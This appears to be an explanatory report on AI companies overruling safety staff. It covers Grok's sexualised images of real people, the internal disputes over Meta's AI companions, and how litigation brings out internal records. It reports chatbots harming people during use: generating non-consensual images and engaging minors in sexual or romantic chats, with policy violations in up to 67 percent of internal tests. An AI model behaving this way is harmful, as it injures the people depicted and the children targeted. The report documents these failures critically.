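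Around the time of that meeting, three members of xAI's small safety team announced that they were leaving. Vincent Stark was head of product safety, Norman Mu led a team on post-training and reasoning safety, and Alex Chen led work on the model's personality and behaviour. Gold doesn't say why they left, and the timing alone doesn't show that they left in protest. The following month, a former employee said that Musk wanted a more "unhinged" model because "safety means censorship, in a sense, to him", according to Futurism's *Safety Last*, which cited The Verge.

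xAI answered CNN's questions with an automated email that read "Legacy Media Lies". Musk said publicly in January that he was not aware of any naked underage images from Grok, that it would refuse to produce anything illegal, and that the company fixed such bugs immediately. By the middle of that month xAI had restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, and Grok appeared to have new guardrails, according to CP24's *Elon Musk’s Grok appears to modify image generation after outcry* (2026). The Post found that Americans could still make the images in Grok's separate app.

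In November 2026, after Virginia and Oregon sued, the company gave a fuller reply under its new name, SpaceX Super Intelligence. It called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and said it had acted promptly to tighten protections when "bad actors" misused the tool (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*).

User choice is a reasonable argument for letting an adult write erotica with a chatbot, but it does not justify letting a stranger use one to undress a woman in a photograph, because she did not choose it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told CNN that guardrails slow the model down, use more computing power and sometimes block harmless requests. Those drawbacks might persuade an executive to accept a looser filter on fictional characters, but they are a poor reason to have no filter on photographs of real people.

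The evidence that Musk overrode anyone is weaker than the evidence of his general attitude. The account of the meeting comes from one unnamed person, and none of these reports identifies a specific safeguard that staff proposed and Musk refused. The Virginia and Oregon complaints draw heavily on news coverage, so they add little independent support. New Mexico, which sued on December 1, alleges that employees, testers and users repeatedly warned the defendants. Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) notes that the state's announcement does not date the warnings.

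### Safety teams with little authority

When former employees complained that Musk had dismantled xAI's safety department, he replied that safety was everyone's job, according to MEXC's *Everyone’s job is safety* (2026). This is partly right, because a safety team cannot fix a product whose engineers ignore danger. But it doesn't settle who can stop a launch. Two people told the Post that for most of 2025 xAI's AI safety team had only two or three members, compared with dozens on similar teams at rivals. Safety teams at X repeatedly warned their managers that the AI tools could produce sexual images of children or celebrities, and had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact. When staff don't know whom to contact, a warning can easily go unanswered without any executive deciding to reject it.

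The problem extends beyond xAI. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations. Many described unclear accountability, incentives that worked against them and employers who acted mainly under outside pressure. If a company acts only when journalists or regulators press it, an internal memo may have no effect until the harm is public.

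*It's about power* (Widder and colleagues, 2023) looked beyond AI companies, surveying 115 software practitioners and interviewing 21 about their own ethical concerns. Even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve those concerns, partly because they did not want to risk their jobs. Frequent reorganisations also hindered the ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed, by breaking up the relationships they relied on to persuade people. In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which worked on the dangers of far more advanced AI. Within about a year, the company had dispersed the team to other parts of the organisation. Jan Leike, who had co-led it, resigned days after the GPT-4o launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

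Staff who cannot block a decision have to keep arguing, which can be risky. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges that the company fired him in September 2025 after he repeatedly complained about Grok's safety, and shortly before he was due to present his concerns to its leaders. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) describes his lawsuit, which no court has yet decided.

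All three interview studies rely mainly on people who raise concerns and include little from the executives who hear them. They are good evidence of what it is like to object inside a technology company, but they cannot show how often the objectors were right. Most of Widder and colleagues' participants were also not safety staff.

### The disputes nobody hears about

Disputes that become public are a biased sample of all disputes between safety staff and executives. When an executive agrees to a delay, nobody has much reason to contact a reporter, and the harm that would have made news may never happen. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has 100 disputes and safety staff win 70 of them. If one in ten of the losses becomes public but only one in 100 of the wins, outsiders will hear of about three losses and 0.7 wins on average. They will think that executives overrule safety staff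 about 80 percent of the time, when the true figure is 30 percent.

The April 2025 update has the same problem. By then OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o focused on personality and helpfulness, but it has not said how often testers felt uneasy about a version that turned out to be fine.

Some safety staff who lost an argument have presumably kept quiet because of confidentiality agreements, so press coverage may understate the number of overrides, even if it overstates their share of all disputes. In June 2024 several current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to exempt workers from such agreements so that they could warn regulators and the public.

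## Meta's AI companions: one dispute as the documents record it

A lawsuit can expose a dispute that no employee would have risked leaking, because confidentiality agreements do not shield a company's files from discovery. New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta began over social media, but on November 7, 2025, the state won a fight to bring records about AI chatbots into the case, according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025). On January 26, 2026, a week before the trial, a court filing with internal emails and messages about the chatbots became public. The emails and messages date from early 2024, when Meta was releasing its AI companions and some of its safety staff objected.

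The state alleged in the filing that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", had rejected the recommendations of its "integrity staff" and declined to impose reasonable guardrails. According to Tech Policy Press, the court had already dismissed Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as a defendant. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) gives the fullest account of the messages. Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents that the state cited, so any account in them of what he wanted is secondhand.

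### The messages

| Date | Author | Type of document | Subject | First-hand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Ravi Sinha, head of child safety policy | Internal message | Objects to romantic characters under 18 for adults | Yes, for his own view |
| Soon after, in reply | Antigone Davis, global head of safety | Internal message | Agrees with Sinha | Yes, for her own view |
| February 2024 | Employee with a redacted name | Internal message | Passes on Zuckerberg's view of limits on sexual content | No |
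| February 20, 2024 | Unnamed | Meeting summary | Describes Zuckerberg's wish for fewer restrictions | Not his own words; unclear whether the writer was present |
| March 2024 | Two unnamed employees | Exchange of messages | Discuss the refusal of parental controls | Yes for the staff's request, no for Zuckerberg's decision |
| Unclear | Nick Clegg, then head of global policy | Email | Questions sexualised companions | Yes, for his own view |

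The same message can be first-hand on one point and hearsay on another. An employee who writes "we asked for this" is describing something he or she took part in, but if the employee adds "and the boss said no", that part may only be repeating what a manager said.

Reports differ on the date of the meeting summary. The Western Journal puts the meeting on February 24, but it cites the Guardian for what the messages showed, and the Guardian's *Meta Allowed Minors Access to Sex-Talking Chatbots Despite Staff Concerns, Lawsuit Alleges* (2026) gives February 20. Reuters also gives February 20, but the Guardian follows the Reuters story too closely to be independent confirmation. February 24 was a Saturday, a less likely day for a meeting. February 20 is almost certainly right, although Reuters' wording leaves it unclear whether that is the date of the meeting or of the summary.

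The headlines combined three questions on which Zuckerberg reportedly took different positions: whether adults could have romantic chats with characters presented as minors, what companions minors could use, and whether parents could turn the chatbots off. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) later addressed the first two separately, with one order about under-18s' romantic chats and another about adults' role-play.

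### Adults and characters presented as minors

Meta's staff used "U18" for both companion characters and people under 18. In January 2024, Sinha objected to a product that would create romantic under-18 characters for adults. He did not think making and marketing it was "advisable or defensible". Davis agreed that safety staff should push to block adults from creating these companions, because "it sexualizes minors". Parental controls or a ban on teenage users would not have prevented these chats, because no real child takes part in them.

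According to the February message, Zuckerberg believed that adults should not be able to interact with "U18 AIs for romance purposes". That message is the only evidence of his view on this point, and it suggests he agreed with Sinha and Davis. It is unclear whether they persuaded him or he already thought so.

The meeting summary and the February message can both be accurate. According to the summary, Zuckerberg wanted to "allow adults to engage in racier conversation on topics like sex". This does not show that he approved what Sinha opposed, because an adult can have a racy conversation with a character presented as an adult.

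According to Reuters, the Wall Street Journal found in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots included overtly sexualised underage characters, contrary to what the February message would suggest. Perhaps nobody turned Zuckerberg's reported view into a rule, or perhaps the company had a rule but enforced it badly. Either would be a serious failure, and might frustrate a child-safety team more than an open refusal, but neither would mean that Zuckerberg rejected the advice.

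### Minors' access to companions

According to the same February message, Zuckerberg believed that Meta should block companions from sexually "explicit" conversations with "at least younger teens" (the second phrase is Reuters' paraphrase). A reader of the headlines could easily have missed this restriction.

The restriction was also narrow. It left open what would happen with older teenagers, and it did not cover romance without explicit sex, so a 14-year-old could have had a chatbot boyfriend without breaking it. In the March exchange, employees wrote that staff were working on "Romance AI chatbots" that under-18s would be allowed to use.

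Reuters began its report with a stronger claim, that Zuckerberg approved minors' access to companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions. Teenagers did have access, but none of the messages Reuters quotes describes him approving it. The closest is the line in the meeting summary that Meta should be "less restrictive than proposed", and it is hard to know what he was loosening without seeing the proposal. The line would strongly support Reuters' claim if staff had proposed to keep teenagers out altogether, but not if they had proposed limits on what adults could talk about. The summary's remark about adults and racier conversation fits the second possibility somewhat better, though a single meeting could have covered both.

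It is also unclear what safety staff recommended for teenagers. Some objected to Meta building chatbots for companionship, including romantic and sexual interactions. Clegg, who led global policy until early 2025, feared that sexual interactions might become the main way teenagers used the companions. "Is that really what we want these products to be known for," he asked in an email, adding that a backlash from society was inevitable. The email is good evidence that the disagreement reached Meta's senior leadership. But Clegg's job was much wider than safety, and the passage is partly about Meta's reputation. It contains no specific proposal, such as a minimum age.

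A ban on explicit conversations protects teenagers only if the chatbots follow it. Damon McCoy, a New York University professor who testified as an expert for the state, cited internal Meta tests in which chatbots violated the company's content policies up to 67 percent of the time, according to NYU's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. That figure was the worst result, so it is not an estimate of how often an ordinary conversation went wrong. It is still a very bad result for a product open to teenagers, and it makes Zuckerberg's reported instruction weak evidence of what teenagers encountered.

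### Parental controls

The evidence that Zuckerberg refused a safeguard is strongest on parental controls. In March 2024 one employee told another that "we" had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI [generative AI] off", but that "GenAI leadership pushed back stating Mark decision". Reuters took the exchange to mean that Zuckerberg had rejected the controls, which is the natural reading.

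The leaders of the generative AI group may instead have known only that Zuckerberg wanted a less restrictive product, and concluded that this ruled out an off switch. Or they may have used his name to end an argument. Managers in large organisations often do this, and employees rarely check. The employee who wrote this account would have heard of any decision by Zuckerberg only through those leaders.

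Small changes in wording can hide this uncertainty. Aaj TV's *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (2026), a version of the Reuters story, corrected the employee's grammar to "stating Mark's decision", which reads more like a reference to a particular decision. The headline is a worse mistake, because no court had said this; the state had alleged it and attached some documents.

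The timing of the refusal is also slightly uncertain. Mashable's *Court documents show Meta safety teams sent warnings about romantic AI conversations* (2026) places it before the companions launched. Reuters dates the employees' exchange to March and the release only to "early 2024", so the product may already have been in use when they discussed the decision.

None of the messages Reuters quotes includes a reason for the refusal. According to the meeting summary, Zuckerberg wanted a narrative based on "general principles of choice and non-censorship", but those principles would be a poor reason to refuse an off switch. It would give parents a choice they did not have, and it would not change what the chatbot could say to anyone who kept it on. It would take a choice away from teenagers, and he may have objected to that. He may also have worried about lower usage, or thought the controls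 would take too long to build.

A Meta representative told Engadget that parents had "long been able to see" whether their teenagers were chatting with AIs on Instagram (*Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*). A parent who objected to these chats would still have wanted a way to turn them off.

### Meta's reply

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, accused New Mexico's attorney general of "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture". He said that even the selected documents showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit AIs not be available to younger users and that adults not be able to create under-18 AIs for romantic purposes.

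Stone's second point is largely right. It closely matches the February message and is a good answer to the claim that Zuckerberg wanted explicit chatbots for children. But Stone calls Zuckerberg's view a "direction", while the message, at least as Reuters describes it, reports what Zuckerberg believed. Meta is also relying on an employee's second-hand account to show what Zuckerberg wanted in February, so it can't dismiss the March exchange merely because it is second-hand. It could fairly say that the March account is weaker, since it passed through more people.

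Stone did not address parental controls in the statements that Reuters quotes. Meta's statement to Engadget described its current plans for parental controls but did not deny that Zuckerberg had turned them down in 2024.

Meta's charge of cherry-picking is harder to test. Parties to a lawsuit pick the documents that help their case, and Reuters then picked quotations from the state's selection. This could easily have left out an email in which a safety employee accepted the final plan, or one in which an executive explained the refusal. It could also have left out more warnings. Meta has the rest of each conversation, so its complaint would be stronger if it had pointed to a specific missing document that changes the account.

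Stone also attacked Reuters' headline that Zuckerberg "blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors". In posts reproduced in Daring Fireball's *Meta’s Response to Reuters Report on ‘Romance AI Chatbots’ for Teenagers* (2026), he wrote that the story's own documents contradicted it. He is half right. The headline is literally defensible, because a parental off switch is a curb and, by the employee's account, Zuckerberg blocked it. But most people would take the headline to mean that he blocked a rule against sexual conversations with minors, and the February message suggests otherwise, at least for explicit conversations with younger teenagers.

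### The content risk standards

A document made public five months before the messages complicates the picture of this dispute as one between safety staff (Sinha and Davis) and an executive (Zuckerberg).

In August 2025 Reuters reported on internal Meta rules called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The rules ran to more than 200 pages and defined which chatbot behaviours Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable, according to *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids*, the Reuters report as carried by Dawn. One provision made it "acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". The rules also barred some behaviours. For example, a chatbot could not describe a child under 13 in terms indicating that the child was sexually desirable, according to *Meta backtracks on rules letting chatbots be creepy to kids*.

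Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards, according to the document, which Meta confirmed was genuine. Most outsiders would expect some of these people to object because of their jobs. A chief ethicist presumably counts as safety staff, as do policy staff who write a product's rules.

The approvers may have thought the rule was right. Romance between teenagers is common in novels and films, and someone drafting rules for role-play might have started from there, though that would be a strange route to a rule about "a child". They may also have been following their leaders. *Meta backtracks on rules letting chatbots be creepy to kids* retells Reuters' reporting that Zuckerberg had told his team to make the chatbots as engaging as possible after more cautious versions seemed "boring". Meta would not comment on his part in the rules.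 Or the approvers may have signed a very long document without reading every example closely. The list of approvers is consistent with all three explanations.

Meta's explanations are hard to reconcile. It told Reuters that the approval in the document was an error. According to The Decoder, Stone called such content "inconsistent with our policies". A representative told Engadget that the passages were hypotheticals and had never been policy. But examples in a rulebook show staff how to apply the rules, so a hypothetical conversation marked "acceptable" works as policy for whoever is training the chatbot. The claim of error is more plausible, although it means that several departments made the same error.

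The documents do not show when the romantic provision was introduced. Senator Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, asked Meta who had approved the policies and how long they had been in effect, and demanded every version of the standards. If the provision was older than Sinha's message, child-safety staff were objecting to a product whose rules their colleagues had already loosened. If it came after February 2024, the people who wrote it may have been putting Zuckerberg's reported view into practice, since that view left room for roughly this kind of content, "romantic or sensual" but not explicit.

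The standards therefore don't refute the state's account, but they weaken the idea that Meta's safety staff all agreed. Sinha and Davis, who were senior, were firm about characters under 18, but other employees with some responsibility for safety signed a rule that allowed chatbots to flirt with children.

### The suspension of teenagers' access

After Reuters reported on the standards, Meta removed the passages that allowed romantic role-play with children. Mashable's claim that Meta also "paused" teenagers' use of its chatbots that August is probably too strong. The Decoder describes a narrower change, in which Meta blocked conversations with teenagers about self-harm and romantic content, and Senator Markey (2025) was still asking Meta to stop minors' access altogether, with a reply due by September 29. In October Meta announced that it would build parental controls for AI characters,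 about 19 months after the employee wrote that staff had pushed for them.

In January 2026, the week before the messages became public, Meta went further and blocked teenagers from its AI characters while it built special versions for them, Oreskovic (2026) reported in Fortune's technology newsletter. Meta told Engadget that the pause would last until the updated version was ready, and described it as part of keeping its promise of parental controls.

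For teenagers, the suspension was a stronger measure than the off switch staff had wanted in March 2024. It covered every teenager Meta could identify, while an off switch protects only children whose parents find and use it. The suspension suggests that Meta could do without teenage users of the characters for a while, which makes the earlier refusal harder to defend as a practical necessity. But Meta was days from trial and may have accepted a loss it would not have accepted two years earlier, and the suspension is not an admission that Zuckerberg was wrong in 2024.

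Meta has since added parental tools to the separate Meta AI app. Parents can see the topics their teenagers raise with the assistant but cannot read the conversations, according to Hutchinson's *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (2026). They can also restrict what their teenagers do in the app, according to MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026).

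### Whether Zuckerberg overrode his safety staff

The five conditions of an executive override give a different result for each question.

| Condition | Adults and characters presented as minors | Minors' access to companions | Parental controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific recommendation | Yes: block adults from creating romantic under-18 characters | Unclear: staff objected, but no quoted message asks Meta to keep minors out | Yes: let parents turn the chatbots off |
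| Made by safety staff | Yes: Sinha and Davis | Yes for some of the objections; Clegg was a policy executive | Likely, though the employees are unnamed |
| Reached someone with authority | Likely, since Zuckerberg reportedly had a view on it | Likely, for the same reason | Yes, on the employee's account: GenAI leadership |
| Decision against it | No: Zuckerberg reportedly agreed | Partly: he reportedly opposed explicit chats with younger teens, but Meta let teenagers use companions | Yes, on the employee's account |
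| Shaped product or conduct | No decision against the advice; underage characters appeared anyway | Yes: teenagers had access until January 2026 | Yes: Meta announced such controls only in October 2025 |

If the February message is accurate, executives did not overrule staff on role-play for adults. The state may well be right that Meta rejected its staff's advice on minors' access, but the quoted messages don't include that advice. The proposal that Zuckerberg reportedly found too restrictive would be the most useful document to see.

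The refusal of parental controls fits the definition well. Even if GenAI leadership had misunderstood Zuckerberg or exaggerated what he said, the refusal would still be an override by those leaders, who apparently had the power to refuse and did so. To attribute it to Zuckerberg, the state would need a witness who heard his decision or a message in which he gave it. The leaders who cited "Mark decision" are the obvious people to ask.

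## How internal documents reach a court and how companies resist

A party to a lawsuit can make Meta's generative AI leaders answer questions under oath about the "Mark decision" on parental controls, whereas they can decline to answer a reporter. Internal records come out by five main routes, each with its own gaps.

| Route | Who can use it | What it tends to yield | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
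| Discovery requests and depositions | The parties to a lawsuit | Long email threads, drafts and test results, with explanations under oath | Anything unwritten, already deleted or privileged |
| Attorney general's subpoena | A state's chief legal officer, often before suing | Documents and sworn answers about a suspected violation | Much of it stays confidential unless the state sues |
| Whistleblower disclosure | A current or former employee | Documents, and a person who can explain them | Whatever that employee never saw or kept |
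| Press leak | Anyone with access and a willing reporter | Early news of a dispute | The rest of the thread, and often the source's name |
| Unsealing | The parties, news organisations or members of the public who ask the judge | Exhibits already in the court's files | Discovery material that nobody filed |

Disclosure by one route often leads to disclosure by another. Lawyers who have read a leaked memo know what to request in discovery, and an exhibit they attach to a motion may become public when a judge unseals it.

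An attorney general who can subpoena a company before suing can base the complaint on the company's own records instead of press reports. The company can fight the subpoena, and California complains that OpenAI resisted the subpoenas OpenAI received. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, has similar powers. Axios reported that it has demanded information from seven companies about the harm chatbots may do to children and teenagers.

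Whistleblowers can explain what a document meant to the people who wrote it, but a company may try to keep them out of the case. New Mexico wanted to subpoena Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher who claimed that the company's lawyers had interfered with research on youth safety. Meta would not consent, arguing that his testimony was irrelevant, according to Briefly's *Meta balked at turning over AI chatbot records in lawsuit*.

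### The fight over Meta's chatbot records

Discovery covers only material relevant to the case. In federal court, the burden of producing it must also be proportionate to what is at stake, and state courts apply broadly similar limits. Many discovery disputes are about where those limits lie.

New Mexico sued Meta before the company released its AI companions. When the state later asked for internal records about chatbots, Meta objected that they were irrelevant and outside the scope of the case. In a filing on October 10, 2025, it also called the request "entirely infeasible with just two months until the close of fact discovery". The state won at a hearing on November 7, but Axios reported that it was not yet clear which records Meta would have to produce. They could range from a few policy documents to years of messages from everyone who worked on the product.

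Meta's objection to the timing had some force, because searching a whole product group's files takes weeks, and lawyers then have to check the results for privileged material. Its objection to relevance was weaker, because warnings about a chatbot that flirts with children bear on the state's claim that Meta misled the public about safety, even if Meta built the chatbot after the state sued.

The wording of a claim can greatly affect what evidence reaches the court. In the social media cases then heading to trial in California, the plaintiffs were suing over particular design features, such as autoplaying videos and infinite scroll, and Axios expected no evidence about chatbots. A plaintiff who accuses a company of misleading the public about safety can introduce evidence about a later product more easily than one who sues over a single feature.

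### What a deposition can add

Documents seldom give the reason for a decision, so lawyers try to get it from witnesses. They can question an individual executive, or they can require the company to choose someone to speak on its behalf and prepare that person on a list of topics. The second method avoids questioning several witnesses who each say that a colleague would know, but it works badly if the company sends someone unprepared.

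In the copyright litigation that authors and newspapers brought against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang found in March 2026 that OpenAI's chosen witness, Vinnie Monaco, was not properly prepared. She also found that his answers and the pattern of objections had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the examination, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). In the same order, she required OpenAI to hand over portions of a journal kept by its president, Greg Brockman, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The journal had first come to light in Elon Musk's separate lawsuit against Altman. Journals like this may contain an executive's reasons for a launch decision even when emails do not.

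### Legal advice and business advice

Attorney-client privilege is the strongest ground for withholding a relevant document. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court extended it to ordinary employees as well as top executives. Upjohn, a drug company, had sent managers a questionnaire about suspicious payments to foreign officials so that its general counsel could give legal advice. The Court protected the managers' answers but not the facts in them, so the government could still ask the managers about the payments.

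Suppose the Larkfield researcher writes to the company's lawyer, reports that 31 of 200 test chats went wrong, and asks whether the law requires the company to warn users. The privilege covers the message but not the test results, so the injured user's lawyers can obtain the spreadsheet and question the researcher about how he ran the test.

Many messages about a product mix legal and business questions. A launch memo may include a question for a lawyer about liability and one for a vice president about revenue. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considers whether legal advice was the primary purpose of the message. The federal appeals court in Washington has accepted a message as privileged if legal advice was "one of the significant purposes". A company could therefore have to hand over a memo in one court that it could withhold in another. The Supreme Court agreed to consider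 the question but dropped the case in January 2023 without deciding it.

Under either test, copying a lawyer on an email does not protect it. If the researcher emails the vice president to advise a delay and copies the lawyer, he is still trying to change the launch date. He has not asked the lawyer for anything, and he would have written the same email without her.

Labeling a document as legal doesn't do much to protect it either. In a copyright case that authors brought against Meta, an employee who was not a lawyer had changed the status of an internal entry to "LEGAL_REVIEW". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to protect what he wrote next, because he was "just implementing a business compliance policy". The court let Meta withhold entries by three lawyers in the same document because they contained legal advice. OpenAI lost a similar dispute in October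 2025, when Wang ordered it to produce Slack messages and emails about its training data. She found that most of them were not legal advice, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025).

A company normally lists the documents it is withholding in a privilege log so that the other side can challenge its claims. Claiming privilege over too many documents can delay a case even if the company later produces them. *Meta To Face Sanctions Bid Over Addiction MDL Privilege Log* (Atkins, 2026) reports that school districts and attorneys general suing Meta over social media said in March 2026 that they would seek sanctions because Meta had removed more than 73,841 documents from its logs and produced them months after fact discovery closed. By then the depositions are over, so it may be too late to question the people who wrote the documents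 about them.

Privilege also has drawbacks for the company. OpenAI deleted two sets of pirated books in mid-2022, and its lawyers later told the authors suing it that the reason was "non-use". OpenAI then argued that it could not disclose any reasons without revealing legal advice. At a deposition, its witness named people involved in the decision but, on counsel's instruction, would not discuss the reasons. Wang ruled that OpenAI had waived its privilege. Judge Sidney Stein set that ruling aside in *Opinion & Order* (2026), holding that "non-use" revealed no legal advice, although he called the instruction to the witness improper.

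A company cannot rely on its lawyers' advice at trial and also withhold that advice. An executive who tells a jury "the lawyers cleared the launch" may therefore have to let the plaintiff read what the lawyers wrote. OpenAI kept its lawyers' advice confidential partly because it had promised not to claim a good-faith belief that its conduct was legal.

### The crime-fraud ruling on Meta's research

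A client who uses legal advice to further a crime or fraud loses attorney-client privilege. This crime-fraud exception became important in the District of Columbia's lawsuit against Meta, which concerns social media and teenagers, not generative AI.

Meta had produced four documents in which its researchers discussed advice from its lawyers. The District's lawyers pointed out that the documents might be privileged, and Meta took them back. Judge Yvonne Williams of the District's Superior Court read all four in private and ruled on October 23, 2025, in *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, that Meta could not withhold them.

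By Williams's account, researchers in two of the documents passed on advice to remove parts of research showing Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use it. The third document concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health, and the fourth concerned a presentation for executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content. Williams noted that the lawyers had advised researchers to "remove", "block", "limit" and "update" their work. The messages dated from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta was already facing the federal social media litigation.

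Williams rejected the District's other arguments, that Meta had waived its privilege by publicly denying that it buried research and by letting the researchers testify in general terms about lawyers' involvement. But she found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed legal advice in order to "obfuscate" its potential liability. She treated this as misconduct within the exception, which in the District covers more than crime and fraud.

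Probable cause is a low standard. Williams wrote in a footnote that she was not deciding whether Meta had in fact committed a crime, fraud or misconduct. Newspaper readers could easily have mistaken the ruling for a finding that Meta destroyed evidence.

Meta answered that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. Meta asked Williams to reconsider. Curley (2026) reported in *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs* that Williams refused in January 2026 and said Meta could not use "sleight of hand" to recharacterise the messages.

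Within days, two judges in California considered the same four documents and left the privilege in place. The federal judge, Peter Kang, gave a different picture of the first two. They discussed possible changes to the wording of a study proposal, and the wording "ultimately" stayed as it was. Lawyers' suggestions did change the slides in the fourth document. But Meta confirmed that it still had versions from before and after the advice, and Kang ordered it to produce them. He reasoned that nobody had destroyed evidence if the plaintiffs could compare the versions. If the earlier versions turned out not to exist, they could ask him again. Berman (2026), in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*, sets out this reasoning document by document. ("Spoliation" is the legal word for destroying or altering evidence.)

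The other judge, in Los Angeles, held that lawyers may advise on the direction of research and on whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, cites that ruling prominently in its *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supports Meta's challenge to Williams' orders. The Chamber argued that lawyers routinely help companies reduce legal risk, for example by warning staff not to write "this is negligence" when they are only guessing. It also complained that Williams had refused to consider new evidence after reading the documents, whereas Kang had the employees' sworn statements.

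The Chamber represents companies that want to keep such advice private, but it is right that "obfuscating" liability is too vague a test, because almost any careful edit makes a plaintiff's job a little harder. Its example of correcting a guess is less helpful to Meta. Such a correction makes a document more accurate, while removing a true statement because an investigator might read it makes the document less informative.

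Meta asked the District's highest court for a writ of mandamus, an emergency order to a lower court. The court refused in July 2026. It would have intervened only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" Williams' conclusion, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026). The refusal left her orders in place, but the appeals judges did not have to decide whether they would have ruled the same way. In California, Kang again refused to apply the exception in May 2026, this time rejecting a request from state attorneys general. Kang did order Meta to produce the original version of a disputed slide deck, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026).

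Kang's approach is more convincing on what happened to the documents because he had more evidence and gave the plaintiffs a way to check Meta's account. But comparing two drafts only shows what a lawyer changed. It cannot recover the results of a study that a lawyer persuaded the company not to run. Companies generally have no duty to create evidence against themselves, so a cautious legal department can lawfully leave much less to discover.

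### The duty to preserve chats

A company must keep relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. Its lawyers should then issue a litigation hold, an instruction to stop deleting them. For chats this usually means turning off automatic deletion, which might otherwise erase messages after a day, before anyone requests them.

General unease about the law does not trigger the duty to preserve evidence. OpenAI deleted its pirated books before anyone had sued it over them, and Wang declined to treat the deletion as destruction of evidence on the basis of "substantial legal uncertainty" alone. OpenAI later recovered versions of both sets of books, though the plaintiffs say they are incomplete.

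Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can act on lost electronic records only if the company should have kept them, lost them by failing to take reasonable steps to preserve them, and cannot restore or replace them. Suppose the user's lawyer writes to Larkfield threatening to sue, and the company leaves its chat system on a 30-day deletion setting. The vice president's messages about the launch are deleted. If the researcher still has the whole conversation on his own account, the judge cannot penalize Larkfield under Rule 37(e), because the messages can be replaced.

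If no copy survives and the loss harms the user's case, the judge can order whatever is needed to repair the harm, such as letting her lawyers tell the jury about the missing messages. Severe penalties require proof that Larkfield meant to deprive her of the messages; carelessness is not enough, even if the loss badly damages her case. With that proof, the judge can tell jurors to presume that the messages were unfavourable to the company, or enter judgment against it.

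Missing chats can damage a company's case. Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, brought an antitrust case against Google over its app store. Google had let employees use a chat setting that deleted messages after 24 hours. In 2023 the judge told jurors they could infer that the lost messages would have hurt Google, and Epic won.

### Protective orders, sealing and the ChatGPT injury cases

Judges usually issue a protective order early in a case to limit who may see confidential material and how it may be used. These orders help plaintiffs as well as companies, because judges are more willing to make a company produce sensitive records when they can control how the records are used. Wang relied partly on a protective order when she ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence*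 (2026).

The public has a stronger claim to see a document once lawyers file it with the court. A company that wants it sealed (kept out of public view) must give the judge a reason. For filings that bear closely on the merits of the case, federal courts in California require "compelling reasons", and embarrassment is not enough.

OpenAI failed to meet that standard on December 3, 2026, in the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. It had asked Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley to seal all of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, citing British Columbia's privacy law, the police investigation and an American law on electronic communications. Corley pointed out that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy and the province opposed it. She called a "blanket" request "particularly inappropriate" when the press had already published many of the conversations. She allowed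 narrow redactions, mainly of advice on weapons and explosives, and ordered the release of the rest on December 8, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

The ruling gives leaks a second use in court, since a company has trouble arguing that something should stay secret when people have already read it. The conversations show how ChatGPT answered the shooter, but not who at OpenAI wanted to call the police or who decided against it.

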